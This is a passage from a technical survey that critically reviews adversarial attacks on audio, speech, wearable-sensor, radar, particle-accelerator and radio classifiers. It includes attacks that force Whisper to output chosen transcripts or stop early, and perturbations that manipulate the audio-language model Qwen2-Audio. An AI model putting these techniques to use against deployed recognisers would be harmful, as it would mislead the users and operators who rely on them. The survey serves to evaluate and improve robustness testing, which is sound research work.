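| Recurrent (LSTM), encoder only | 91% | 23 dB |
| Transformer, encoder and decoder | 100% | 37 dB |
| Transformer, encoder only | 100% | 40 dB |
| Three versions of Wav2Vec2 | 100% | 32 to 35 dB |

By this measure, transformers are much easier to attack than recurrent networks, although they were harder to attack under PGD. Olivier and Raj conclude that the relative strength of attacks depends on the architecture and that researchers should test several attacks on several architectures. The recommendation is sound, but their PGD attack was untargeted and their Carlini-Wagner attack was targeted, so the reversal could come from the attack's goal rather than its optimiser. Running a targeted PGD attack on the same recognisers would separate the two effects.

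### Whisper

Whisper was trained on 438,000 hours of English speech, and its multilingual versions on another 243,000 hours. It handles background noise and unfamiliar recordings well. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) tested whether this robustness extends to adversarial noise. They ran 200 steps of PGD on 75 LibriSpeech recordings and compared Whisper with a transformer trained only on LibriSpeech. The table gives word error rates for four of the multilingual Whisper models.

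| Model | Parameters | Clean | White noise, 0 dB | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech transformer | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Whisper base | 74 million | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper medium | 769 million | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |
| Whisper large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

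White noise at 0 dB is as strong as the speech, while a perturbation at 40 dB has a hundredth of the speech's amplitude. On each Whisper model in the table, PGD did slightly more damage than noise a hundred times as large. Whisper small handled random noise far better than the LibriSpeech transformer but was about as vulnerable to PGD, so its varied training data had helped only against random noise.

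PGD may also have missed some errors. Olivier and Raj ran a version with an L∞ limit of 0.0015 and reported an average SNR of 49 dB. It raised Whisper large's error rate to 38.8%, more than the L2 version did at 40 dB, even though the L2 budget easily allows perturbations that quiet. The 49 dB figure is doubtful, however. If a perturbation changed every reading by the full 0.0015, the SNR would reach 49 dB only if the speech had a typical amplitude of 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum, which is very loud for recorded speech. If the true SNR was below 40 dB, the L2 attack may not have missed any errors.

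The ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack had trouble with Whisper because the first word or part-word of the target was especially hard to force. Doubling the weight on that item in the loss solved the problem. The attack then produced the exact target sentence for 53% to 94% of the recordings on most models, and for every recording on one model. These rates come from only 17 recordings, so one recording changes a rate by about six percentage points. Olivier and Raj state that they counted only successes with an SNR above 30 dB, but the averages for the two largest multilingual models were 29.5 and 26.6 dB, so some of the counted successes must have fallen below that threshold.

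The part of Whisper that identifies the language is a much easier target. It is an ordinary classifier, and 30 steps of PGD at 45 dB were enough to make it choose the wrong language. The word error rate then rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian speech.

Olivier and Raj added random noise to each input as a defence. On Whisper base, this lowered the error rate under PGD at 35 dB from 90.3% to 35.6%, but raised the error rate on clean speech from 3.4% to 9.6%. They don't mention averaging gradients over the added noise, so an adaptive attack that does so might do better.

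### Speech and audio-language models since 2025

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that Whisper remains highly vulnerable to attack. Earlier attacks optimised a new perturbation for each recording, but many researchers now look for one short sound that works on any recording. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Shen, 2025) studies one such sound, which makes Whisper end its transcript too soon. On smaller models, Shen could make the sound less audible and keep most of its effect.

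PGD is still a standard point of comparison. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) uses it to raise the CTC loss of the correct transcript, within a limit set by each recording's SNR. It also tests white noise at the same SNR as a control, to show how much of the damage any sound of that loudness would cause. *TransferBreaker* compares Auto-PGD, 1,000-step PGD and other attacks at the same SNR of 27 dB, where the perturbation has about 1/22 of the speech's amplitude. It repeats some tests at SNRs from 17 to 37 dB, which gives something close to a robustness curve, with SNR in place of the budget.

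An audio-language model takes a recording and written instructions and answers in text, so there may be no single correct transcript to attack. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) describes an untargeted attack on one such model, Qwen2-Audio, that needs no transcript. The attack alters the recording to push the model's internal representation of it away from that of the original. The paper uses random noise of similar size as a control.

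The attack limits the perturbation to 0.01 or 0.1, on a scale where the loudest possible reading is 1. How large these limits are relative to the speech depends on how loud the recording is. For speech that peaks at 0.3, they correspond to about −30 dB and −10 dB on Carlini and Wagner's scale. The lower limit is close to Carlini and Wagner's 2018 average, and the higher one allows a perturbation that peaks at a third of the speech's peak.

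Perturbations made for these newer models can also be fragile. In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025), resampling the altered audio to 8,000 samples per second lowered the attack success rate to between 13.0% and 43.5% on three models.

### Classifying sounds

A sound event classifier, such as one that distinguishes dog barks from sirens, gives one label per clip. Attacks from image research need little change here because there are no alignments to handle and no sentence to match. *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (2019) uses FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner for untargeted attacks, with white noise as a control. *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers* (2020) adds BIM. Abdullah and colleagues measured a 99% transfer rate for a single-label recogniser, which suggests that sound event classifiers also lack the protection against transfer that whole sentences provide.

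*Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) compares several attacks by success rate and time. The codec attack, the new method in the comparison, makes its changes in the compressed code that a neural network uses to store sound. CGAN and FAPG are also trained generators, like *GENADA* for time series. One set of results is as follows:

| Attack | Untargeted success | Targeted success | Seconds per clip |
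|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8.9% | 3.6% | 0.95 |
| PGD | 45.7% | 12.6% | 2.49 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 77.6% | 66.2% | 13.27 |
| FAPG | 82.1% | 80.8% | 0.015 |
| CGAN | 93.7% | 93.6% | 0.016 |
| Codec attack | 96.6% | 77.7% | 0.007 |

Of the three gradient attacks, those that ran longer succeeded more often. The Carlini-Wagner attack took five times as long as PGD, which might close some of the gap if given the same time. The Carlini-Wagner attack failed on 22% of clips, although the original version should fool the classifier on nearly every clip given enough steps. This suggests that it stopped too early or had an added limit. The times for the generators exclude training. Comparing the success rates of a codec attack and PGD is fair only if their perturbations are equally large or equally audible.

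The gap between FGSM and PGD also varied with the data. It was small on a set of everyday city and household sounds, where untargeted attacks succeeded 44.9% of the time with single-step FGSM and 50.1% with multi-step PGD.

*Attacking UTMOS* (2026), which studies a model that rates speech quality, describes penalty attacks such as Carlini-Wagner as more successful and less distorting than attacks with a fixed distortion limit. AttackBench found no such general rule on images, and none of these audio studies gives each attack the same number of queries.

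*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) uses PGD to compare classifiers instead of attacks. It tests them at five budgets, attacking the predicted species and the internal features separately. At a budget of 0.001, the attack on the features had almost no effect on any model, with or without adversarial training. At 0.2, every model did badly, and one of the adversarially trained models kept a score of 0.13, where 1 means that the attack had no effect. Testing at either budget alone would have made the classifiers look nearly the same.

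## Body-worn motion sensors and transfer between people and devices

A phone or watch can also record how its wearer moves. Its accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes, including the pull of gravity, and its gyroscope measures how fast the device turns about each axis. Activity recognition uses these readings to tell whether the wearer is walking, sitting or climbing stairs, and some fall alarms depend on it. People move differently and wear their devices in different places, so an attacker who has studied one device may fail to fool another.

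### From movement to a label

A recogniser cuts the stream of readings into windows of equal length, often overlapping by half. At 50 readings per second, a 2.56-second window holds 128 readings per axis, or 384 numbers for a three-axis accelerometer. Some recognisers reduce each window to a few dozen statistics before classifying it, while convolutional networks take the raw readings. According to *WearGuard*, a large body of recent work is based on deep networks.

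Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, made adversarial windows for one recogniser and tested them on others. They changed the type of model, the wearers, the sensor's position and the dataset in separate experiments. A journal version, *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems*, followed in 2024. Both use accelerometer readings from three datasets. (UCI stands for the University of California, Irvine, and has nothing to do with the single-channel series of the UCR archive.)

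| Dataset | People | Activities | Where people wore the sensors | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | 30 | 6 | Phone at the waist | 10,299 |
| MHEALTH | 10 | 12 | Chest, right wrist and left ankle | 5,133 |
| Daily Log | 7 | 6 | Phone and watch, wherever each person chose | 16,434 |

The attacks were FGSM, BIM with 50 steps, BIM with momentum, Carlini-Wagner, and the saliency-map attack JSMA. The budgets were 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9 on data scaled to lie between −1 and 1. These budgets are large. If a dataset's readings run from −20 to 20 metres per second squared, a budget of 0.5 allows a change of 10 metres per second squared, about the acceleration due to gravity.

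Sah and Ghasemzadeh note that windows perturbed by BIM still look similar to the originals at a budget of 0.9, and they attribute this to BIM's small steps of 0.018. But 50 such steps can add up to 0.9, so the small step size does not by itself keep the total perturbation small. The average size of the perturbations would show how much of the budget BIM used.

### Why transfer is a poor measure of strength

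Suppose recogniser A changes its answer when a window moves by 0.30 in some direction, and recogniser B changes its answer at 0.35. A perfect minimum-norm attack on A stops at 0.30, so B still answers correctly. A cruder attack that moves the window by 0.5 in the same direction fools both. AttackBench would rank the minimum-norm attack higher because it found the smaller perturbation, but a transfer test would rank it lower.

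Sah and Ghasemzadeh's comparison of attacks shows this reversal. They trained a small neural network on 45 statistics per window and attacked it with a budget of 0.5. They then tested the resulting adversarial examples on five other classifiers trained on the same data: a decision tree, a random forest, nearest neighbours, logistic regression and a support vector machine. The table gives untargeted success rates on the network, then the average over the other five classifiers.

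| Attack | UCI | MHEALTH | Daily Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 100%, then 21% | 100%, then 15% | 100%, then 15% |
| BIM | 99.8%, then 86% | 97%, then 82% | 89%, then 59% |
| BIM with momentum | 99.8%, then 87% | 96%, then 82% | 88%, then 63% |
| FGSM | 95%, then 85% | 87%, then 80% | 78%, then 72% |
| Saliency map | 83%, then 43% | 72%, then 44% | 62%, then 29% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack was the most successful on the network it was computed on and the least successful elsewhere. The size of the perturbations probably explains much of this, because the attack's objective doesn't reward going far past the network's decision boundary, while FGSM and BIM could change every statistic by 0.5. An evaluator could test this by giving all the perturbations the same size.

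Comparing attacks with the same budget is fairer. On Daily Log, FGSM did worse than BIM on the source network but better on the other classifiers. On UCI and MHEALTH, it did slightly worse than BIM on both the source network and the other classifiers. FGSM tends to use more of its budget than BIM. BIM and its momentum version are the most closely matched, since they take the same number of steps. When the target was "sitting", the momentum version did worse than BIM on the source network in all three datasets, but better on average on the other classifiers. On UCI, it succeeded on 96% of windows on the source network, compared with 99% for BIM, and on 47% on the other classifiers, compared with 34% for BIM.

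The two versions of the study define success differently. The preprint counts every wrong label as a success, while the journal version counts only changes of label and leaves out windows the target model already misclassified. The published scores fit only the journal's definition. On UCI, nearest neighbours misclassified 21% of clean test windows, but the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded only 7% of the time against it, which is too low if every wrong label counts.

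The preprint also recommends decision trees and nearest neighbours for wearables, on the grounds that they resist attacks better, but the journal version drops this recommendation. The evidence for decision trees is weak. Attacks designed for the tree fooled it on about 40% of UCI windows, while BIM attacks computed on the neural network fooled it on 86% with the same stated budget. Unless the budgets used different norms, the attacks designed for the tree missed more than half of the errors possible within that budget.

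As with the tables of features, perturbing a window's statistics instead of its readings can produce impossible inputs, such as a maximum below the mean.

### Other wearers, positions and datasets

For the remaining experiments, Sah and Ghasemzadeh used convolutional networks on raw readings. They first trained one network on about half the people in each dataset and another on the rest. On UCI and MHEALTH, networks trained on one group classified 61% to 81% of the other group's clean windows correctly, and untargeted attacks transferred well. On Daily Log, the networks were only 25% and 34% accurate on the other group, and untargeted attacks transferred less often. Targeted attacks mostly failed to transfer between the two groups, and on Daily Log they did not succeed at any budget.

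Sah and Ghasemzadeh conclude that individual differences protect against targeted attacks. But Daily Log's participants chose where to carry their devices, so its two groups may have differed in sensor position as well as in how they moved. Individual differences also make ordinary activity recognition harder, and *Embedded Inter-Subject Variability in Adversarial Learning for Inertial Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) is a recent attempt to address this.

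The tests of sensor position used MHEALTH, whose participants wore three identical sensors.

| Attack made on, then tested on | Accuracy of the tested network on clean windows from the other position | Untargeted success | Success with "sitting" as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, then left ankle | 19% | 0–40% | About 0% |
| Right wrist, then chest | 24% | Up to more than 90% | Up to 80% |
| Left ankle, then right wrist | 20% | Up to 98% | 0% |

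Sah and Ghasemzadeh conclude that attacks transfer better between sensors that are close together. Their targeted results fit this conclusion but cover only three pairs of sensors and one target activity. Their untargeted attacks transferred very well from the ankle to the wrist, which does not fit it.

The test is also odd because it gives an ankle recogniser windows recorded at the chest, and the recogniser misclassifies four in five of them even without an attack. Under the journal's definition, the success rate therefore covers only the remaining fifth. A real attacker would have to alter the ankle sensor's own readings, so a better test would compute a perturbation on the chest network and add it to the ankle recording from the same moment.

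Changing the dataset changes the people, devices and processing at once. The table gives untargeted success rates on the target network at the smallest and largest budgets. Carlini-Wagner has one column because it does not use a budget, and its results hardly varied.

| Source, then target | FGSM, 0.1 and 0.9 | BIM, 0.1 and 0.9 | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI, then MHEALTH | 0.1% and 36% | 0.2% and 26% | 0.03% |
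| Daily Log, then UCI | 12% and 83% | 7% and 55% | About 6% |
| MHEALTH, then Daily Log | 24% and 31% | 21% and 38% | About 13% |

On the source networks, BIM at the largest budget succeeded on at least 98% of windows, and Carlini-Wagner succeeded on all of them. Targeted attacks never succeeded when transferred from UCI to MHEALTH or from MHEALTH to Daily Log.

From Daily Log to UCI, the highest targeted success rate was 11.7%, and even this may not reflect transfer. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM made the source network predict "sitting" on 0.4% of windows and the target network on 11.5%. Since the attack rarely worked on the source network, the UCI network may just label many disturbed windows as sitting. Testing it with random noise of the same size, a control used in several speech studies, would show how often this happens.

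Sah and Ghasemzadeh recommend training on private data, on large datasets from daily life, or on the individual user's data. Private data could make it harder for an attacker to build a good substitute model, but it would not protect the model against an attacker who obtains a copy of it. The neural network trained on Daily Log, which they consider the most robust dataset, still failed on 89% of windows under white-box BIM.

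### Radar and the frames that matter

A radar sensor can record gestures from across a room, without a device on the body. It produces a series of frames, each a small image that maps distance against speed. In *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (2021), Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues attacked three networks that classify six hand gestures from 50 such frames. The networks were 66% to 74% accurate on people who were not in the training data.

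All the attacks were targeted. Ozbulak and colleagues allowed one second per attack, kept the values within the range found in real recordings, and rounded them to whole grey levels. They trained each architecture twice, on data from different people, which gives a direct measure of transfer between people. The table shows success rates over 1,000 attempts.

| Network that supplied the gradients | Tested on | BIM | Carlini-Wagner | Padding only |
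|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D convolutional | Itself | 100% | 97% | 84% |
| 3D convolutional | Version trained on other people | 79% | 54% | 68% |
| ResNeXt | Itself | 100% | 99% | 74% |
| ResNeXt | Version trained on other people | 35% | 31% | 51% |
| Convolutional with LSTM | Itself | 100% | 84% | 78% |
| Convolutional with LSTM | Version trained on other people | 13% | 11% | 73% |

Carlini-Wagner's white-box rates are lower mainly because of the time limit. In one second it could run about 72 steps on the smallest network, while BIM could run about 200. Carlini-Wagner's median L2 perturbation was still smaller than BIM's on two of the three networks (0.50 against 0.79 on the 3D convolutional one), but BIM's perturbations were smaller in L∞.

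Ozbulak and colleagues measured how much each frame mattered by replacing one frame at a time with a neutral one and recording the change in the correct class's logit. The Carlini-Wagner attack changed the frames with the largest effect most. These frames usually showed the gesture itself, while the neutral frames that pad out short recordings received much less perturbation.

An attacker can also leave the gesture unchanged and alter only the padding, as in the last column of the table. This attack fails on most long gestures, which have little or no padding to change, and its median L2 perturbations were 4 to 17 times as large as BIM's. It is clearly weaker than BIM by white-box standards, but it transferred more often in 9 of the 11 combinations of source and target network, including those that changed the architecture. The same reversal appeared in the wearable study, and larger perturbations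 may again be part of the reason.

Ozbulak and colleagues overstate how much harder a perturbation is to see when it is spread over many frames. They divide an L2 size of 3.45 by 30 frames to get 0.115 per frame. But the squares of the per-frame L2 sizes add up to the square of the total, so the correct divisor is the square root of 30, which gives 0.63.

### What a real sensor would allow

The wearable attacks could change every number in a window independently, but a real accelerometer's channels depend on one another because they record the movement of a single device. A phone lying still with one axis pointing up reads (0, 0, 1) in units of gravity. Adding 0.2 to each reading gives (0.2, 0.2, 1.2), a vector of length 1.23. The length must be 1 when a phone is at rest, whichever way it is turned, so these readings would mean that the phone was accelerating. If the phone has a gyroscope,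 that should also record any change in tilt.

Attacks on recorded body poses already include limits of this kind. *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (2019) penalises sudden joint accelerations and keeps the skeleton plausible, but still makes a network label drinking as jumping. *Physics-constrained Attack against Convolution-based Human Motion Prediction* (2023) adds limits on bone length and on changes over time to PGD. Plain PGD did the most damage, but the constrained attack was only a little weaker. This result may not carry over to accelerometers, where the constraints are different.

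Sampling and filtering add further limits. When windows overlap by half, each reading belongs to two of them, so an attack that perturbs each window separately may give the same reading two different values. The UCI data had also been noise-filtered before the attack, so someone who interferes with the sensor itself would have to produce a perturbation that survives the filter.

Getting access to the sensor readings may be the hardest part of an attack. *A-Live* (2026) notes that motion readings usually travel through secured parts of a phone's system, which makes them difficult to alter. An attacker can instead try to disturb the sensor from outside. *Siren Song* (2025) describes how sound adds a false, wave-shaped acceleration to the true one, and how slow sampling can make this false signal look like a slower movement. For example, a tone of 5,001 hertz, sampled exactly 50 times a second,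 gives the same readings as a movement that repeats once a second.

Such an attacker can choose the tone's pitch, loudness and timing, which is far less control than setting 384 numbers freely. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) reports that sound affects only one axis on some sensors and lists precise control of all three axes at once as an open question.

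Researchers have begun to test attacks under similar limits on Wi-Fi, which can reveal a person's movements because the body changes how radio waves cross a room. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition* (Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues, 2026) uses such an attack to stop a device from spying on people. A router perturbs the known signal that receivers use to measure how the waves travel. It computes each change from past measurements alone, without access to the model, window length or sampling rate that the device uses. All the receiver's antennas pick up the same altered signal, so the attack cannot set their readings separately.

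In a live radio test, the attack cut the recogniser's accuracy by more than half while 99.7% of data packets still arrived. The perturbation's amplitude had to be about 63% of that of the signal it altered.

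## Beam-loss monitors at CERN: a budget taken from the instrument

A perturbation budget can also be based on the errors an instrument makes when nobody is tampering with it. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) set such a budget for a network at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. The network helps operators of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator, turn a crystal to the right angle. Fink and colleagues used white-box attacks to test whether plausible sensor errors could change the network's output.

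### A crystal turning in the beam

Some particles stray from the beam and form a halo around it. If they hit a superconducting magnet, they can heat it until it stops superconducting. A bent silicon crystal can steer them into an absorber instead, because charged particles that enter almost parallel to its atomic planes follow the curve, an effect called channeling. At full energy the angle must be right to within 2.4 microradians, which is 2.4 millimetres at a distance of a kilometre. Redaelli, Aberle and colleagues report in *Crystal Collimation of Heavy-Ion Beams* (2024) that the best crystals cleaned lead-ion beams up to seven times better than the standard system.

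To find the angle, operators rotate the crystal slowly and watch two beam-loss monitors, one near the crystal and one at the absorber. The monitors detect the radiation produced when beam particles hit equipment. D'Andrea, Azzopardi and colleagues (2022), in *Prospects to Apply Machine Learning to Optimize the Operation*, describe how the losses change as the crystal turns. Far from the right angle, the crystal scatters particles like any other block of material, and the losses beside it stay on a plateau. During channeling, fewer particles collide with the crystal's atoms, so those losses drop into a "well" while losses at the absorber rise. Next to the well is a second, slightly lower plateau, where particles bounce off the curved planes.

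The network, which Ricci (2025), in *Characterization, Control and Alignment of Crystal Collimators*, describes in detail, assigns one of three classes:

- **Channeling:** the full pattern is present.
- **No channeling:** there is no recognisable pattern.
- **Partial well:** there is a dip but no second plateau. Diagonal planes in the crystal cause this, and they trap particles less efficiently.

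Each monitor gives one reading per second. The network's input window lasts four times the crystal's bending angle divided by its rotation speed. For a 50-microradian bend and a speed of 1 microradian per second, that is 200 seconds, or 200 readings from each monitor.

If the network labels channeling as a partial well, operators may have to scan the same range again more slowly. Scanning the crystal's whole range at 1 microradian per second takes about 5.5 hours, and Ricci puts the cost of running the LHC at more than 100,000 Swiss francs an hour. Repeating the full scan would therefore cost over half a million francs, though repeating a short stretch would cost far less. D'Andrea and colleagues consider the opposite mistake, a false report of channeling, more harmful. For now, an operator confirms the angle, and alignment normally uses low-intensity beams, so neither mistake is likely to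 damage the machine directly.

### Errors without an attacker

Fink and colleagues allow two kinds of error. The monitors' electronics add noise to each channel independently, while fluctuations in the beam affect both monitors at once. At time step t, the change to channel c is

δ(t, c) = σ(c) · [0.10 · s(t) + 0.02 · r(t, c)],

where σ(c) is the standard deviation of that channel within the window, s is the shared error and r is the independent one. The attack chooses every s and r between −1 and 1. No reading can therefore change by more than 0.12 standard deviations, close to the 0.1 that most studies of the UCR archive use.

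The shared term makes this budget much tighter than an ordinary L∞ limit of 0.12, because the changes to the two channels, in units of each channel's standard deviation, can never differ by more than 0.04. Changes of 0.12 and 0.08 at the same moment are possible, but 0.12 and −0.12 are not. This matters because channeling moves the two signals in opposite directions, and a shared error, which moves them in the same direction, cannot reproduce that part of the pattern.

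Fink and colleagues chose 0.10 and 0.02 after analysing the noise in normal recordings, and call them a conservative upper bound on plausible fluctuations. They do not publish the noise levels, so readers cannot check this. The budget also scales with the window's standard deviation. In a window with a deep well, most of that deviation comes from the well, so the budget grows with the signal even if the noise does not. In a flat window that contains only noise, the budget is 12% of the noise's standard deviation. About nine in ten ordinary Gaussian errors would be larger than that, so the bound can't be conservative there.

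### Preprocessing inside the attacked network

Before classification, the software normalises each channel of the window and then adds zeros on the left until the window has 630 time steps. A standard attack library would perturb the normalised, padded window, which can create inputs that no recording could produce. For example, if a normalised channel is (−1, −1, 1, 1) and the attack raises the last value to 1.1, the channel's mean becomes 0.025, but normalisation always gives a mean of 0.

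Fink and colleagues avoid this by treating the preprocessing as an extra layer at the front of the network:

1. Start with the recorded window and the attack's variables, s and r.
2. Scale them by the budgets and standard deviations, and add the result to the recording.
3. Normalise the altered window using its new mean and standard deviation.
4. Add the zeros, which the attack cannot change.
5. Run the network, compute the loss, and follow the gradient back through all these steps to s and r.

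All the variables have the same limits, −1 and 1, so ordinary L∞ PGD can optimise them without code changes. Carlini and Wagner had similarly passed gradients back through DeepSpeech's frequency step to the sound recording.

Leaving out either part of the preprocessing lets the attack change the model's input in ways the real software would not allow. If the attack keeps the original mean, raising every reading by a tenth of a standard deviation seems to change the whole input, but the real software subtracts the new mean, which removes the change. The padding matters even more, because 430 of the 630 steps in a 200-reading window are zeros, and an attack that may alter them can change more padding than signal.

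### How many windows change class

The network correctly classifies 93.9% of the 296 test windows. Fink and colleagues ran PGD from two libraries, Foolbox and ART, with the same settings. They then checked whether each successful perturbation still worked after passing through the real preprocessing. The table gives robust accuracy before and after that check.

| What the attack could change | Library | Reported by the attack | After the check |
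|---|---|---|---|
| Shared and independent errors, full preprocessing | Foolbox | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| The same | ART | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| The same, with the original mean and standard deviation kept | ART | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| The same, with padding included | ART | 71.6% | 91.9% |
| Any change up to 0.12 per reading, full preprocessing | Foolbox | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| Any change up to 0.12 in the normalised input, padding included | Foolbox | 9.5% | 76.7% |

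The last attack would have made the network look almost useless, but most of its successes depended on impossible inputs.

The first two rows differ only in the library. Foolbox changed the class of 13 more windows than ART did, so ART's version missed at least that many errors. True robust accuracy is at most 79.4%.

The last two rows are harder to interpret. Fink and colleagues say that the check accepts only perturbations that fit their noise model. If so, two attacks not designed for that model found more valid errors than the attack that was designed for it, and the 79.4% is at least 12.5 points too high. More likely, the check tests only the padding and the limit on each channel, as one passage of the paper suggests, and not whether the errors in the two channels are consistent with each other.

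The paper also departs from the usual definition of robust accuracy by counting every window whose predicted class does not change, even if the original prediction was wrong. The share of windows that are both correct and stable could be up to six points lower.

Fink and colleagues then trained the network further on PGD examples:

| Shared and independent budgets | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
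| None | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| 0.10 and 0.02 | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| 0.20 and 0.04 | 39.2% | 57.8% |

The paper's headline gain of 18.6 points comes from the largest budget, which is twice the estimated noise, but at the estimated noise level the gain is 6.8 points. Without an attack, the improvement is one window out of 296. The original network's robust accuracy also halves when the budget doubles, so the result depends heavily on a noise estimate that readers cannot check.

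No formal verifier tested either network. Normalisation divides by a standard deviation that depends on the input, and exact solvers for piecewise-linear networks cannot handle that step directly.

### One perturbation for many windows

During a scan the window moves forward one reading at a time, and operators watch how the class probabilities change. A run of wrong labels could mislead them where a single one might not. As with overlapping windows of motion data, each reading must have the same value in every window that contains it.

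Fink and colleagues therefore optimise one perturbation of the whole scan to cause errors in as many of the chosen windows as possible. Their example targets windows 190 to 205, where the correct class is channeling. The perturbation lowers the probability of channeling throughout these windows, and the network outputs partial well instead, which is the mistake that could make operators repeat a scan.

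The task is easier than it sounds because neighbouring windows are nearly identical. If each holds 200 readings, the first and last of these 16 windows share 185 of them. A perturbation that fools one window has a good chance of fooling the rest, if the network is not very sensitive to small shifts in time. Fooling the network for several hundred steps would be a harder test.

This is also a single example, on a recording chosen because it contains all three classes. Fink and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and give no success rate for other scans. They did not try to create a false run of channeling, which would be the more harmful mistake.

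### Worst cases and ordinary noise

A worst-case search suits a deliberate attacker, who will use any perturbation that works, but sensor noise isn't chosen to change the classifier's output. In a linear classifier, errors that all push the score the same way add up, while errors in random directions mostly cancel. With 400 equally weighted readings (200 from each monitor) and errors of equal size, the worst case shifts the score √400 = 20 times as far as random errors typically do, and noise would practically never produce it.

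Foolbox changed the class of 20.6% of the windows, so for at least one window in five, some error within the budget would mislead the network. This percentage doesn't measure how often noise would actually do so, and that frequency could be close to zero.

Only a formal proof could bound the harm, and it would cover only errors within the budget. If the noise is Gaussian and the budget is three standard deviations, a single reading stays within the budget 99.7% of the time, but all 400 readings in a window stay within it only about a third of the time.

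Fink and colleagues did not compare their attacks with random noise, the simplest way to estimate how often errors occur in practice. They could have added random errors of the same size to the 296 windows and counted how many changed class. Noise recorded from the monitors would be even better, because beam fluctuations may drift slowly, and a slow drift could resemble a well more often than independent errors would.

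Other physicists, Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), built the instrument's uncertainty into the attack's objective in *MiniFool*. They divide each change to a measurement by that measurement's uncertainty, square the results and average them. The attack minimises this average plus a penalty on the classifier's score for its original answer. The average measures only the size of the perturbation relative to the uncertainties, though they treat it as a measure of how probable the perturbation is. Random errors would give an average of about 1, so a perturbation across hundreds of readings with an average of 0.1 is smaller than almost any set of random errors. Even so, random errors would hardly ever produce its particular pattern.

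*Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* (Flek, Jungs and colleagues, 2026) adds more restrictions to PGD. The attack targets networks that classify simulated particle collisions. It may move each measurement by at most three times its uncertainty, which for momentum is 2% of the value. Its objective also penalizes large changes and changes to the overall distribution of any measurement. The attack changed 2% to 3% of the predictions across three tasks. On one task, a second network trained to tell altered collisions from originals did no better than chance.

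They also report that a simple rule with fixed thresholds was unaffected on that task. The comparison favors the rule, because they computed the perturbations from the network's gradients and then applied them to the rule. One of the rule's thresholds is a momentum of 60 GeV, and a 6% change could push values between 60 and 63.8 GeV below it. An attack aimed at the rule would therefore change some of its outputs.

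### Noise as the yardstick in radio

Radio engineers also measure perturbations against noise, but in radio a real attacker could transmit the perturbation. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, attacked a network that takes 256 numbers as input and identifies which of 11 modulation schemes (ways of carrying data on a radio wave) a signal uses. They measured the perturbation-to-noise ratio, which is the perturbation's power divided by the power of the noise already in the channel. In decibels, it equals the perturbation-to-signal ratio plus the signal-to-noise ratio. If the signal is 10 dB stronger than both the noise and the perturbation, the perturbation-to-noise ratio is 0 dB.

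Sadeghi and Larsson call a perturbation imperceptible if it is no stronger than the noise. This is generous, because a perturbation at that limit roughly doubles the unwanted power, and a receiver that tracks its noise level might detect the increase. *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024) uses the same limit to test a defence.

The attack is a simple minimum-norm method. It computes one gradient for each possible wrong class, uses bisection to find how far it must move in each direction, and keeps the shortest successful perturbation. At 0 dB, it made the network misclassify every signal at all three noise levels shown. Perturbations with a tenth of the noise's power or less still lowered accuracy considerably.

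Unlike the CERN study, Sadeghi and Larsson's study compares its attack with random noise. They built a universal perturbation from the direction that the gradients of many signals had most in common. With a tenth of the signal's power, it halved accuracy, while Gaussian noise of the same power reduced accuracy much less. The perturbation worked almost as well after a random shift in time, so an attacker would not need to synchronise it with the transmitter.
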